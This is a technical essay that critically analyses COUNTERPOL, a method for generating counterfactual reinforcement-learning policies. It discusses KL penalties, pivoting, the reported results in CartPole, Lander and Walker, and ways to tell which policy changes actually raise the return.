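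The ideal solution in fine-tuning uses the same exponential weighting as the three-action example with reverse KL, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives the factor as exp(reward/β). If half of the reference model's answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the share of correct answers rises to 73% with β = 1, 80% with β = 0.72, 88% with β = 0.5 and 99% with β = 0.2. Each reduction in the weight β moves the model further from the reference. COUNTERPOL's two-action agent, by contrast, stays at 0.8 for every k below the threshold, because the target then determines the result.

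Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the frontier for such right-or-wrong rewards and shows that its slope at the solution is 1/β. To get 90% correct answers, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman argues for specifying the share of correct answers and calculating β from it, because β has no clear meaning on its own. This is a good argument for COUNTERPOL's use of a target, and it applies equally to k, which COUNTERPOL still leaves the user to set.

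Fine-tuning also provides evidence on whether one can simply make k tiny. In theory this is harmless, since every k below the threshold has the same solution. In fine-tuning, the ideal solutions for different values of β likewise all lie on one frontier. Plotting reward against KL divergence is a common way to evaluate fine-tuned models, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes. In practice, the weight affects how closely training follows the frontier. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained models with eight billion parameters and found that a larger β reached the same reward at a lower KL divergence, so the runs with a weaker penalty had moved further from the reference model than necessary. The direction of KL seemed to matter little in these experiments, probably because the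 models stayed close to the reference, so the finding plausibly carries over to COUNTERPOL's forward KL.

A counterfactual search with a tiny k could go wrong in the same way. It would mostly optimize the return until it met the target, and if it stopped there, it would leave any unnecessary changes uncorrected. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that policy gradient training tends to stay near its starting point, which would limit these changes but might not prevent them.

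Dymetman's toy experiment is an extreme case. A small model generates sequences of three symbols, and the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match are correct. The model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't properly match the last symbol to the first. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on one sequence. A more flexible model, which could represent the ideal solution, also collapsed onto few sequences when training began with a very small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that lowering k in stages is better than starting with a tiny value.

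## How COUNTERPOL searches, and how well it hits its targets

Deshmukh and colleagues keep k fixed, even when the penalty holds a search back, and at intervals replace the policy from which the penalty measures closeness. This reference policy, called the pivot, starts as the original policy, and each replacement is a copy of the search's current policy. Moving the pivot lets the search reach targets that a fixed reference would block, but after the first replacement the objective no longer involves the original policy.

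### The steps

The user supplies the original policy, the target return, the weight k, a tolerance δ, a learning rate, the number of episodes N to play before each change, and the number of changes m between pivots. COUNTERPOL then works as follows:

1. Copy the original policy. The search will change the copy, and the original serves as the first pivot.
2. Play N episodes with the copy and average their returns to estimate J.
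3. If the estimate is within δ of the target, stop. The copy is the counterfactual policy.
4. Otherwise, change the copy's parameters θ by one gradient step (below) and go back to step 2.
5. After every m gradient steps, make the current copy the new pivot.

The gradient step is

θ ← θ − rate × [ sgn(J − target) · ∇J + k · ∇KL(pivot ‖ π) ]

where sgn is 1 if the estimated return is above the target and −1 if it is below. Below the target, the step therefore raises the return, and above it, the step lowers the return. In both cases the KL term pulls the copy back towards the pivot.

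The N episodes from step 2 also supply both gradients:

∇J ≈ (1/L) Σ G · ∇ log π(a|s)

KL(pivot ‖ π) ≈ (1/L) Σ KL(pivot(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

Both sums run over every step of every episode. L is the total number of steps, and G is the return from a given step to the end of its episode. The formula for ∇J is basic REINFORCE. The KL gradient comes from differentiating the second formula, which uses the probabilities of all actions in each state instead of only the action drawn. This avoids the biased gradients that *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* measured for some common sample-based estimates.

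Dividing by L makes the estimated gradient of J too small by a factor of the average episode length, because the true gradient is a sum over the steps of an episode, averaged over episodes. With k = 10 and *CartPole* episodes of 368 steps, the search behaves as if the weight on the average divergence were about 3,680. In effect, it penalises the divergence summed over an episode, so a drastic early push does not count for less when the episode is long. This is arguably a better penalty than the written objective's, but it makes k even harder to interpret.

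### What moving the pivot does

Take the agent with two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and an original policy that picks each half the time. With a target of 0.8 and k = 1, the penalty stopped the search at a return of 0.707. Suppose COUNTERPOL now makes that policy the pivot. The penalty drops to zero, and its slope at a return of 0.8 becomes

(0.8 − 0.707) / (0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.58

This is below 1, so going on to the target of 0.8 is worth the penalty, and the search gets there. With k = 2, it stalls at 0.618, 0.719 and 0.799 with the first three pivots, then reaches 0.8 with the fourth. Moving the pivot also frees the search in the three-choice example, where it got stuck at a return of about 0.0013, because each reset removes the penalty that held it there.

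With pivoting, the penalties no longer measure the total change from the original policy. With k = 1, the KL divergence is 0.094 for the step from 0.5 to 0.707 and 0.024 for the step from 0.707 to 0.8. These add up to 0.118, while the divergence between the original and the final policy is 0.223. If the search made the same change in ten equal steps, the ten divergences would add up to only 0.021. For a small change, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so dividing the search into enough steps can make the total penalty as small as one likes. Rachum and colleagues describe pivoting as letting the policy "walk" away from the original in controlled increments, but controlling each increment doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total.

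In practice the penalty may do even less than this, because COUNTERPOL replaces the pivot after m steps, usually ten, without waiting for the search to stall. Right after a replacement, the copy and the pivot are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The next step is therefore pure policy gradient. Suppose the two-action agent has one parameter, the log-odds of the better action, and the learning rate is 0.1. By the tenth step after the first replacement, the penalty would cancel only about a fifth of the return gradient, since ten steps take the policy no further than about 0.06 from its pivot. At this rate the search replaces the pivot about seven times on its way to 0.8 and never comes close to stalling. A smaller learning rate would weaken the penalty's effect further, but the paper does not give the learning rates used.

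In the two-action problem only one policy has a return of 0.8, so the route doesn't affect the result. But most problems include choices that don't affect the return, and sampling noise shifts the probabilities of those choices too. If the original policy makes such a choice 50–50 and noise shifts it to 51–49, a penalty tied to the original pulls it back. With a moving pivot, 51–49 becomes the new reference point, and the next shift starts from there. If each stretch shifts the probability by 0.01 in a random direction, the typical drift is about 0.37 after 1,340 stretches, the longest average search that Deshmukh and colleagues report.

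Neural networks also cause drift, because a gradient step based on some states changes the outputs in others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this in DQN, a method that always takes the action with the highest predicted value. In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. COUNTERPOL's policies should change less abruptly, because a slight change in an action's probability rarely changes which action the agent takes. But its penalty covers only the states in the current episodes, and each new pivot includes any changes in other states.

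Pivoting can reverse the direction of the KL penalty. For very small changes, forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, so in a long chain of short stretches it hardly matters which one the search uses. If the search solves each stretch exactly, the chain leads to the exponential weighting that belongs to reverse KL. In the earlier example, the agent almost never takes the good action at decision A and takes it half the time at decision B. With a small k, one stretch is enough, and the exact solution is the one for forward KL, which raises the probability of the good action at A from 0.001 to 0.168. With a large k and many pivots, that probability stays below 0.01 and nearly all the change happens at B. Although k was supposed to be harmless below its threshold, with pivoting it can change the explanation an engineer gets from "the agent overlooks an option" to "the agent hesitates".

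### The same device in language model training

Developers of language models use the same trick, usually called a reference reset. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the same reason for it as Deshmukh and colleagues, which is that the KL term comes to dominate the objective and the updates shrink. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the model let training continue for longer.

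There is now some theory about what this does. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study a model that gives one answer per prompt under a reverse KL penalty. If training solves every stretch exactly, the policy after t resets is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(t · r(a)/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. This is also the solution for a single penalty tied to the original with weight β/t, so the pull towards the original weakens in proportion to the number of resets. COUNTERPOL's stretches are too short for the formula to apply directly, but it shows which way things go.

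Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same equivalence and show that it fails in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a separate reward model compare the summaries with human ones. A model with a billion parameters won 62.2% of comparisons after training with a fixed reference and 78.1% after training with resets. No weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. They think the resets steer training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters matter less. Whatever the reason, k and the number of pivots aren't enough to predict where a search with resets will end up.

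That is fine for someone who wants a better model, but less convenient if the purpose is to stay near the original. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, cautions that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means" and weakens the anchor to the base model. Where the anchor matters, it advises keeping the reference fixed and either tightening the penalty or stopping earlier. A counterfactual search also needs an anchor, but a tighter penalty stops it from reaching the target.

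### Training with an early stop

Deshmukh and colleagues proved that COUNTERPOL has the same objective as trust-region training when the target is the maximum possible return, R_max. Both then maximise J(π) − k · KL(pivot ‖ π). The match depends on pivoting, because trust-region methods also measure distance from the latest policy. The algorithms still differ, since trust-region policy optimisation computes a step that respects a distance limit, while COUNTERPOL takes m ordinary gradient steps and relies on k to keep them short, without enforcing a limit.

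The update rule shows that the theorem applies much more widely than to targets at the top of the scale. The target enters the gradient step only through a sign, so as long as the return is below the target, the step is the same whether the target is 100, 150 or R_max. An upward search is therefore ordinary penalised training that stops early, when the return reaches the target. A downward search is the same training with every reward negated, and it also stops when the return reaches the target.

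For the half-trained lander with an average return of 50, the policies for targets of 100 and 150 are therefore two snapshots from one training run, apart from sampling noise, rather than the results of separate searches for the nearest policy. The lander that averages 150 passed through 100 on the way, so any habit learned early in training will appear in both.

Deshmukh and colleagues took their original policies from different points in the agents' training. For *CartPole*, one policy averaged 235.6 and another averaged the maximum of 500. When they asked COUNTERPOL for a version of the better agent that averages 250, the earlier checkpoint already came close to that return. The paper doesn't compare how close the counterfactual policy and the checkpoint are to the 500-point agent. If the counterfactual policy were much closer, that would justify the extra work of running COUNTERPOL.

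### Five environments

The experiments use five standard environments. *CartPole*, *Lunar Lander* and *Acrobot* have a few discrete actions, while *Pendulum* and *BipedalWalker* have continuous ones. In *Acrobot*, a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line and loses a point for each time step it takes. In *Pendulum*, the agent applies a torque to swing a rod upright, and in *BipedalWalker* it controls a two-legged robot. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the *BipedalWalker* agent with PPO, a popular successor to trust-region training, and the other agents with A2C, a policy gradient method that also learns to predict returns.

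| Environment | k | Steps per pivot, m | Episodes per step, N | Tolerance, δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acrobot | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Pendulum | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 37.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| BipedalWalker | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The value for *Pendulum* shows how much the method relies on pivoting. One search had to raise the return from −853.5 to −500. If the original policy had remained the reference throughout, the penalty for an average KL divergence of only 0.0035 would have equaled the entire gap of 353.5 points. The search reached its target after about 175 pivots.

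The main test covers the first three environments. In each one, Deshmukh and colleagues took three checkpoints, set three targets per checkpoint, and ran every combination with three random seeds. The table gives about half of the results, averaged over the seeds.

| Environment | Original return | Target | Return reached | Number of pivots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 235.6 | 250 | 245.0 | 10 |
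| CartPole | 235.6 | 450 | 450.6 | 303 |
| CartPole | 368.2 | 450 | 453.5 | 69 |
| CartPole | 368.2 | 250 | 245.5 | 1,340 |
| CartPole | 368.2 | 50 | 48.2 | 108 |
| CartPole | 500.0 | 450 | 452.1 | 557 |
| CartPole | 500.0 | 250 | 246.0 | 721 |
| CartPole | 500.0 | 50 | 56.4 | 833 |
| Acrobot | −146.7 | −120 | −119.5 | 44 |
| Acrobot | −146.7 | −100 | −100.5 | 31 |
| Acrobot | −146.7 | −80 | −80.6 | 18 |
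| Pendulum | −853.5 | −750 | −773.5 | 15 |
| Pendulum | −853.5 | −1,000 | −996.9 | 1.3 |
| Pendulum | −853.5 | −500 | −507.9 | 175 |

All 27 average returns are within the tolerance. The algorithm stops only when its estimate is within the tolerance, so any search that finishes will appear to have hit its target. The table therefore shows only that the searches finished, which is still a real result, since a search could have collapsed or run forever. Some searches required very little improvement. For example, the *CartPole* agent at 235.6 needed to gain only 4.4 points to come within 10 of 250.

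The return estimates can be poor. Suppose a *CartPole* policy scores 500 in 60% of its episodes and close to 0 in the rest, so its true average is 300. The average of ten episodes will fall between 240 and 260 if exactly five succeed, which happens one time in five. The search checks the average after every gradient step, so a policy like this would soon pass as a counterfactual for 250. For the walker, the check uses only two episodes. Deshmukh and colleagues do not state whether the returns in the table come from fresh episodes or from the ones that ended the search. They evaluated the lander's counterfactuals over 100 landing surfaces, which is a better test.

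### Do nearer targets take fewer pivots?

Deshmukh and colleagues report the intuitive trend that the search needs fewer pivots when the target is closer to the original return. The nearer target needed fewer pivots in 21 of the 27 pairs of targets from the same checkpoint, but the trend holds across all of a checkpoint's targets for only five of the nine checkpoints.

Two of the exceptions, both in *Pendulum*, compare an upward target with a downward one, and there is no reason why making an agent worse should take as long as making it better. The other two are stranger, because the nearer targets took longer to reach even though they lie between the starting point and the farther ones. From 368.2, the *CartPole* search took 1,340 pivots to reach 250 and 108 to reach 50. The standard deviations between seeds, 279 and 17, are far too small to explain this. From −146.7, the *Acrobot* search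 also took longer the nearer its target was, but with standard deviations of up to 19 pivots and only three seeds, that result could be partly chance.

On the early-stopping view, a search for 250 makes the same updates as a search for 50 until the return reaches 250. If the search for 50 reaches its target in 108 pivots, the search for 250 should have been near its own target sooner than that. It must have jumped over the window, from an estimate above 260 to one below 240. The sign then flips, the search climbs back, and it may jump over the window again. I infer this from the update rule, and I assume that Deshmukh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both targets. But I can't see how else the search would take more than a thousand extra pivots.

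This back-and-forth is bad for an explanation. After an overshoot, the pivot may be a policy that scores well below the target, and the penalty then keeps the search close to that policy. The search can end at the right return after many changes that have nothing to do with reaching it. It also takes many episodes, about 134,000 for 1,340 pivots at ten steps per pivot and ten episodes per step.

The agent with a perfect score shows a different problem. It took 557 pivots to lose 50 points, five times as many as the agent that scored 368.2 took to lose 318. When every episode lasts the full 500 steps, the return from step t onwards is the same whatever the agent does, so the true policy gradient is zero and its estimate is only noise. The search presumably wandered at random until the agent began to drop the pole. If so, noise may have determined which weakness appears in the counterfactual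 policy, and a different seed could produce another. Comparing the policies from the three seeds would have helped to check this, but the paper reports only their returns and pivot counts.

### The missing distance

The paper does not report the distance between the final policy and the original for any of the searches, although this is the most important number for a method meant to change the policy as little as possible. It also has no baseline, such as the same search without a penalty, the same search with a fixed pivot and a smaller k, or a checkpoint from ordinary training. Deshmukh and colleagues base their claim of closeness on recordings in which the altered lander and walker still resemble the originals.

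There is a simple yardstick for such a distance. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use Pinsker's inequality to bound how far a return can move when a policy changes. In terms of whole episodes, the bound is

|J(π₀) − J(π)| ≤ B · √(D/2)

where B is the range of possible returns and D is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of episodes. Turned round, it gives the least divergence that any change in return requires. To take a *CartPole* agent from 368.2 to 250, D has to be at least 0.11. The closest policy may well be further away than that, since the bound ignores how the environment works. Still, a final distance of 0.5 would be good evidence that COUNTERPOL makes small changes, and a distance of 50 would be hard to defend without a comparison. One could compute D by replaying recorded episodes of the original policy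 through the final one, at almost no cost.

### Does policy gradient training stay close by itself?

If the penalty does little, closeness has to come from the search itself, and there is evidence that it might. Besides the experiment with handwritten digits described earlier, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. When they used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, performance on older tasks hardly fell as performance on the new task rose. Supervised training on example answers reached similar performance on the new task but reduced performance on the older ones much more.

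To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own answers, which is called on-policy training, and two learned from fixed answers written elsewhere. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. For the same accuracy, the on-policy methods moved the model much less in KL divergence, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* likewise traces the benefit to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty, and finds that refreshing the data once per pass through the training set is enough for much of the benefit. COUNTERPOL is fully on-policy because it plays new episodes with the current copy before every step. An on-policy search can only make actions more likely if it already sometimes takes them, which keeps it away from wholly foreign behaviour.

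More recent results are less encouraging. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using two on-policy methods. One rewarded whole answers, as policy gradient methods do, and the other trained the model to match, word by word, a version of itself that had seen extra feedback. The reward-based method left scores above the starting model's in every category. The self-teaching method improved scores faster at first, but its mathematics score then fell from 56% to 34%, and one variant collapsed. On-policy data alone was evidently not enough to prevent such losses. COUNTERPOL resembles the reward-based method, at least when it searches for a policy with a higher return.

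Luo and colleagues tested reward-based training on a series of five recent tasks that combine images and text, chosen to be less familiar to the model than those in earlier studies. The model forgot a great deal. A KL penalty did not help, and it slowed learning on the new task. They argue that the penalty fails because it compares the policies on data from the current task, while the forgetting occurs on earlier ones. COUNTERPOL's penalty has the same limitation, because it compares policies only in states that the altered agent visits.

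Forgetting is also only a rough measure of how far a policy has moved, because a policy can keep its old skills without staying especially close to where it started. In a small-scale experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), reinforcement learning and a deliberately harsh form of supervised training moved the model's answers almost equally far, by a statistical measure of the distance between samples, but reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting.

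All of this concerns large pretrained models that were being trained to perform better. I know of no comparable measurements for small control policies, or for training that makes an agent worse. Even in a simple case where the target return is higher than the original policy's, policy gradient training isn't guaranteed to find the closest policy. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the original policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its expected return is 0.82, and the target is 0.85.

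| Policy | Best action | Middle action | Worst action | Forward KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Closest policy with a return of 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.823 | 0.068 | 0.0074 |
| Policy gradient without a penalty | 0.091 | 0.843 | 0.066 | 0.0093 |

The policy gradient, with one parameter per action, ends about a quarter further from the original policy than necessary. More importantly, it makes the best action less likely, while the closest policy makes it more likely. The middle action is almost as good as the best one and the agent takes it eight times as often, so the gradient increases the middle action's parameter most and the best action's probability falls.

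Huang and colleagues construct an extreme case, in which the starting policy finds the best answer fairly often, but policy gradient training drives the probability of that answer almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty tied to the original policy doesn't prevent this. Training eventually recovers, but only after an exponentially long plateau. Resetting the reference policy does prevent the drop if the penalty is strong and training solves the problem accurately between resets, which ten noisy gradient steps may not do. Such a detour is acceptable in ordinary training if the policy eventually reaches the best answer. But a counterfactual search stops when it reaches its target. If that happens during the detour, comparing the new policy with the original would suggest that the agent should take its best action less often.

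## What the difference between the two policies says about the agent

A counterfactual policy is a complete network, like the original, so someone still has to find out what it does differently. Rachum and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. COUNTERPOL produces a second policy for the user to inspect, but doesn't divide a change in return among its causes. Deshmukh and colleagues inspected the policies for a lander and a two-legged walker by eye.

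### What changed in the lander and the walker

The original lander, with an average return of 50, started slowly, fell quickly once it had covered half the distance, and came down near the right flag. Deshmukh and colleagues describe four altered landers.

| Target return | Descent | Landing spot |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | uniform, slowing down to land | not described |
| 100 | uniform | slightly further left, between the flags |
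| 50 (original) | slow start, then a quick fall | near the right flag |
| 0 | very fast start, then free fall | outside the flags |
| −50 | not described | further right |

The original walker knelt on its right leg and took its strides with the left. With a target of 150, it walked upright and faster. With a target of 50, it knelt more, dragged itself along slowly and, in one recording, fell over. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the altered policies keep the essential characteristics of the originals, which makes the versions easy to compare.

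All of this comes from their own reading of selected recordings, which show each lander on three surfaces. They measured returns over 100 surfaces, but not landing spots or speeds. Three flights could easily miss an improvement. A safe landing is worth 200 points more than a crash, so if one flight in four changed from a crash to a safe landing and the rest stayed the same, a lander's average return could rise from 50 to 100. Three recordings would then have a 42% chance of including none of the improved flights.

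The pattern across targets is more convincing than any single recording. The landing spot moves to the right as the return falls, and the kneeling eases in one direction and worsens in the other. But the policies for 100 and 150 are probably two snapshots from one course of training, as are those for 0 and −50, so the four policies aren't independent confirmations of the pattern. The lander's reward function also explicitly rewards being near the pad and moving slowly, so anyone who had read it could have predicted that a better lander would do more of both. The comparison might still show which of these shortcomings the agent could fix with the least change.

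### From a difference to a dependence

To use the altered lander as an explanation of the original one, we need an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The altered policy has the target return.
2. No other policy with that return is closer to the original.
3. The ways in which it differs from the original are what changed the return.
4. Those differences therefore show what the original's return depends on.

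There is little reason to doubt that the altered policies roughly meet their targets, and running more episodes would test this. It is much less certain that they are the closest such policies to the original, since the paper reports no distances and has no baseline for comparison. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem gives only partial support, since it covers policies that always succeed and measures closeness with reverse KL.

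Lally and colleagues can guarantee that a change is the smallest possible, but only for one past episode. They compute the best return they can guarantee with no changed actions, then with one, two and so on, and stop at the first number whose return reaches the threshold. The result is minimal because every smaller number has already fallen short. A gradient search doesn't rule out smaller changes this way, so it can't give the same guarantee.

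If the counterfactual policy is not the closest one, the argument weakens gradually. Suppose a lander's policy needs two changes to score 100, but the search has made ten. The ten still include the two useful changes, but the other eight could mislead an engineer.

### Two answers at the same distance

Even a perfect search can mislead if several policies are equally close. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice per episode and earns 1 if the two choices differ, and 0 otherwise. Its policy sees only the step number, so at the second step it doesn't know what it chose at the first. If p and q are the probabilities of going left at each step, the expected return is

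J = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The original policy has p = q = 0.5 and an expected return of 0.5. The target is 0.8. With p = 0.5 + a and q = 0.5 + b, the return simplifies to

J = 0.5 − 2ab

so the target requires ab = −0.15. The forward KL divergence from the original, averaged over the two steps, is

−¼ ln[(1 − 4a²)(1 − 4b²)]

For a fixed product ab, the divergence is smallest when a and b have the same size, which here is √0.15, or about 0.387. Their signs have to be opposite, so there are two solutions, (0.887, 0.113) and (0.113, 0.887), each with a divergence of 0.458.

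The return depends only on whether the two choices differ, and the original policy does nothing to coordinate them. An engineer needs both solutions to see this. Someone who sees only (0.887, 0.113) would conclude that the agent should go left first and right second, and someone who sees only (0.113, 0.887) would conclude the opposite. Averaging the solutions doesn't help, because the average is (0.5, 0.5), the original policy.

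A search with exact gradients would never leave the original policy here, because the KL penalty is flat there and the slopes of J, −2b with respect to a and −2a with respect to b, are both zero. COUNTERPOL estimates its gradients from sampled episodes, so sampling noise would move the search off its starting point and determine which solution it reached. Rachum and colleagues mention that the method may settle on any of several equally minimal policies.

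The natural response is to produce several solutions and look for what they share, as Kobialka and colleagues do with their diverse strategies. For COUNTERPOL, this could mean repeating the search with different random seeds. In this example, three runs, the number Deshmukh and colleagues use in their main test, would all reach the same solution one time in four, and six runs would do so one time in 32.

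The problem doesn't require an exact tie. If the original policy went left at the first step with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5, there would be a single closest policy, but its mirror image would be only about 9% further away. The advice to go left first would then rest on a slight, accidental bias in the original policy. The tie in this example arises because the agent can't see its own first choice. If it could, the only closest policy would leave the first choice at 50–50 and choose the opposite direction at the second step with probability 0.8, which is also the right explanation.

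### Which changes moved the return

Together, the differences between the two policies must have changed the return, because nothing else changed. But some individual differences may not have contributed, because training a shared network in some states also changes its choices in others.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call these side effects churn and measure them as the average change in a network's output over states that were not in the training batch. For a policy that outputs a single continuous action, a training step on state s changes the output in another state s̄ by approximately

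Δπ(s̄) ≈ [∇π(s̄) · ∇π(s)] × g(s)

where g(s) is the direction in which training wants to move the action in s, and the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters. The bracket is large when the same parameters control both states. So if a lander learns to brake harder near the ground, it may also brake harder higher up, where this only burns fuel. The "uniform descent" of the improved lander could be a useful change, or it could be a by-product of better braking at the end.

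Tang and Berseth found clear churn in PPO, the algorithm that trained the walker. PPO limits how far the action probabilities can move in one round, but it enforces the limit only in the current batch of states, so the policy can leave the permitted range elsewhere undetected. Their remedy penalises changes in a second, randomly drawn batch, which reduced churn and usually improved returns. On a simulated four-legged robot with a network four times the usual width, the average return rose from 3,014 to 4,917. The remedy might help COUNTERPOL, but it measures change since the previous update, so, like a moving pivot, it would slow the drift from the original policy without limiting the total drift.

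Side effects can be drastic in states the agent seldom visits. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in Four Rooms, a grid world. By the 60th round of training, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom room. By the 90th, it had lost much of its competence there, because it had few samples from the room and its network generalised poorly. Its performance later recovered, but only because it stayed out of the affected states. Someone who compared the policies inside that room would see a large difference but learn little about how the later agent earned its return.

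One can directly test whether changes were necessary by restoring the original policy's choices in only some states and measuring the return. If the return stays at the target, the changes in those states were unnecessary. Suppose a lander earns 100 if it both brakes in time and steers between the flags, and 0 otherwise. The original policy does each with probability 0.6, independently, so it averages 36. The altered policy does each with probability 0.8, so it averages 64. It also fires the side engines differently just after the start, which doesn't affect the score.

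| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Altered lander | 64 |
| With the original's braking | 48 |
| With the original's steering | 48 |
| With the original's start | 64 |
| Original lander | 36 |

This exposes the incidental change but doesn't divide the credit exactly. Restoring either the original braking or the original steering loses 16 points, for a total of 32, but the whole improvement was only 28. Adding either improvement alone to the original policy gains 12 points, for a total of 24. The totals differ because good braking adds more points when the lander also steers well. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be added gives each change 14 points, for the correct total of 28. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Rachum and colleagues describe a method, SVERL-P, that uses it to divide an agent's performance among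 the features the agent observes. The same calculation could divide a counterfactual's gain among its changes, though the number of combinations doubles with each additional change.

Nobody has yet run this test on a counterfactual policy, but many of the methods it needs exist. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) rank an agent's decisions by how much they matter. They run thousands of episodes, replacing the agent's choice with a default action in a random selection of states each time, and record whether the episode met a condition, such as reaching a certain return. A state gets a high score if episodes often fail when the default action is used there. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) uses the same kind of episodes but ranks decisions by the estimated causal effect of the substitution.

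In Pouget and colleagues' ranking method, the default may be a single action, such as repeating the previous one, or an entire policy. An engineer could therefore treat the counterfactual policy as the agent and the original as the default, and the ranking would show in which states going back to the original's choice reduces performance most. For *CartPole*, they used 5,000 episodes, compared with roughly 134,000 for COUNTERPOL's longest average search.

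One study checked its rankings of states by keeping the agent's own choices only in the top-ranked states and using a default everywhere else. In *CartPole*, the agent needed its own choices in 31% of states to reach 90% of its original performance, compared with 65% when the states were chosen at random. If a counterfactual policy could still meet its target with this many of its changes removed, it would be closer to the original policy and easier to describe.

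Restoring more decisions doesn't always bring the return closer to its old level. As Pouget and colleagues point out, one restored decision can send the agent down a path where its other decisions are still the default ones, and it may fail there. For example, an altered lander that approaches fast and brakes hard could crash every time if it got back only the original's gentle braking, and so score worse than either complete policy. The ranking also has to cover the states the agent meets. In the video game Boxing, the agent recovered only 30% of its performance even with all ranked decisions restored, because three quarters of the states it met had never come up during the ranking.

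Chance makes small effects hard to detect, but a simulator can repeat the same random events in two episodes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that any difference in return then comes from the changed action. For the lander, one could start both versions with the same push above the same surface. The simulator can reuse its random numbers, so there is no need to guess hidden causes from a past flight.

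Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, go further and turn the difference between two policies into sentences. They look for diverging states, where the policies' most likely actions differ or have clearly different probabilities, and where the likely next states also differ. The second condition excludes changes without consequences, since, as *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) stresses, one can't tell from actions alone whether a difference is meaningful. To find diverging states without searching everywhere, Yao and colleagues run an episode and split it whenever the policies disagree, with one branch following each policy. They then use a simple rule-based classifier to group the states into regions.

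In one test, an agent crosses a plane towards a goal. The explanation lists three changes, such as going north instead of east in a certain square, along with a prediction that the agent will collect more reward but spend less time in a strip where the user wants it to stay. The user chooses which outcomes to report, so the explanation can include drawbacks that the return doesn't measure.

Yao and colleagues also keep explanations short by limiting the expected number of changed decisions per episode while maximising the return. By varying the limit, they found every intermediate policy between the current and the best one. A standard method that greedily improves the policy found only some of them in a small discrete problem, and only the best policy in the navigation test. The tests were small, and for continuous problems their method needs a set of candidate policies to start from. But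 a list of three changes is much closer to an explanation than a new network, and one could produce such a list from any pair of policies, including COUNTERPOL's.

### Three questions about a kneeling walker

If the restoration test shows that straightening the walker's leg accounts for its whole improvement, we would know that standing up would raise its return. People who watch the recordings are likely to also ask why the walker kneels and how it learned to.

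The comparison answers neither question. The walker might kneel because its network responds too strongly to a reading from one joint, or because kneeling keeps it steady given how it moves the other leg. Gross and colleagues trained several networks on the same expert's recorded decisions and obtained policies that act alike but differ internally. A policy affects COUNTERPOL's objective only through its action probabilities, so two walkers that kneel for different reasons but always act alike have the same closest counterfactual policies, as long as both networks can represent them. A gradient search might still lead the two networks to different policies because their parameters differ, but it would be hard to tell whether that reflected their reasons for kneeling or was just a side effect.

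Finding out how training produced the kneeling requires the training record. Perhaps the walker found a kneeling gait by chance early on, earned some reward with it and never moved on to another gait. Rachum and colleagues describe a method that scores each piece of training experience by whether its gradient pushed the policy towards a given action or towards a higher return. The method covers only one round of training at a time and misses how an update affects the experience the agent collects next. Rachum and colleagues count 17 papers that explain learning, compared with 192 that explain policies and 105 that explain single actions.

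Yao and colleagues take a related distinction from psychology. A counterfactual explanation describes what alteration to the past would produce a different outcome, while a contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred instead of another. COUNTERPOL finds an alteration, but Deshmukh and colleagues present it as contrastive insight into the agent. This is reasonable if "why does this lander average 50 and not 100?" is a question about what is missing from the lander's behaviour, but not if it is about what goes on inside the network.

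The comparison also can't show everything the return depends on, because it only shows decisions on which the two policies differ. A lander that averages 50 and one that averages 100 both have to stay roughly upright, and both would score terribly if they didn't, but staying upright would not appear in the comparison. Only a downward target has much chance of revealing how heavily the return depends on it.

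### Would a checkpoint explain as much?

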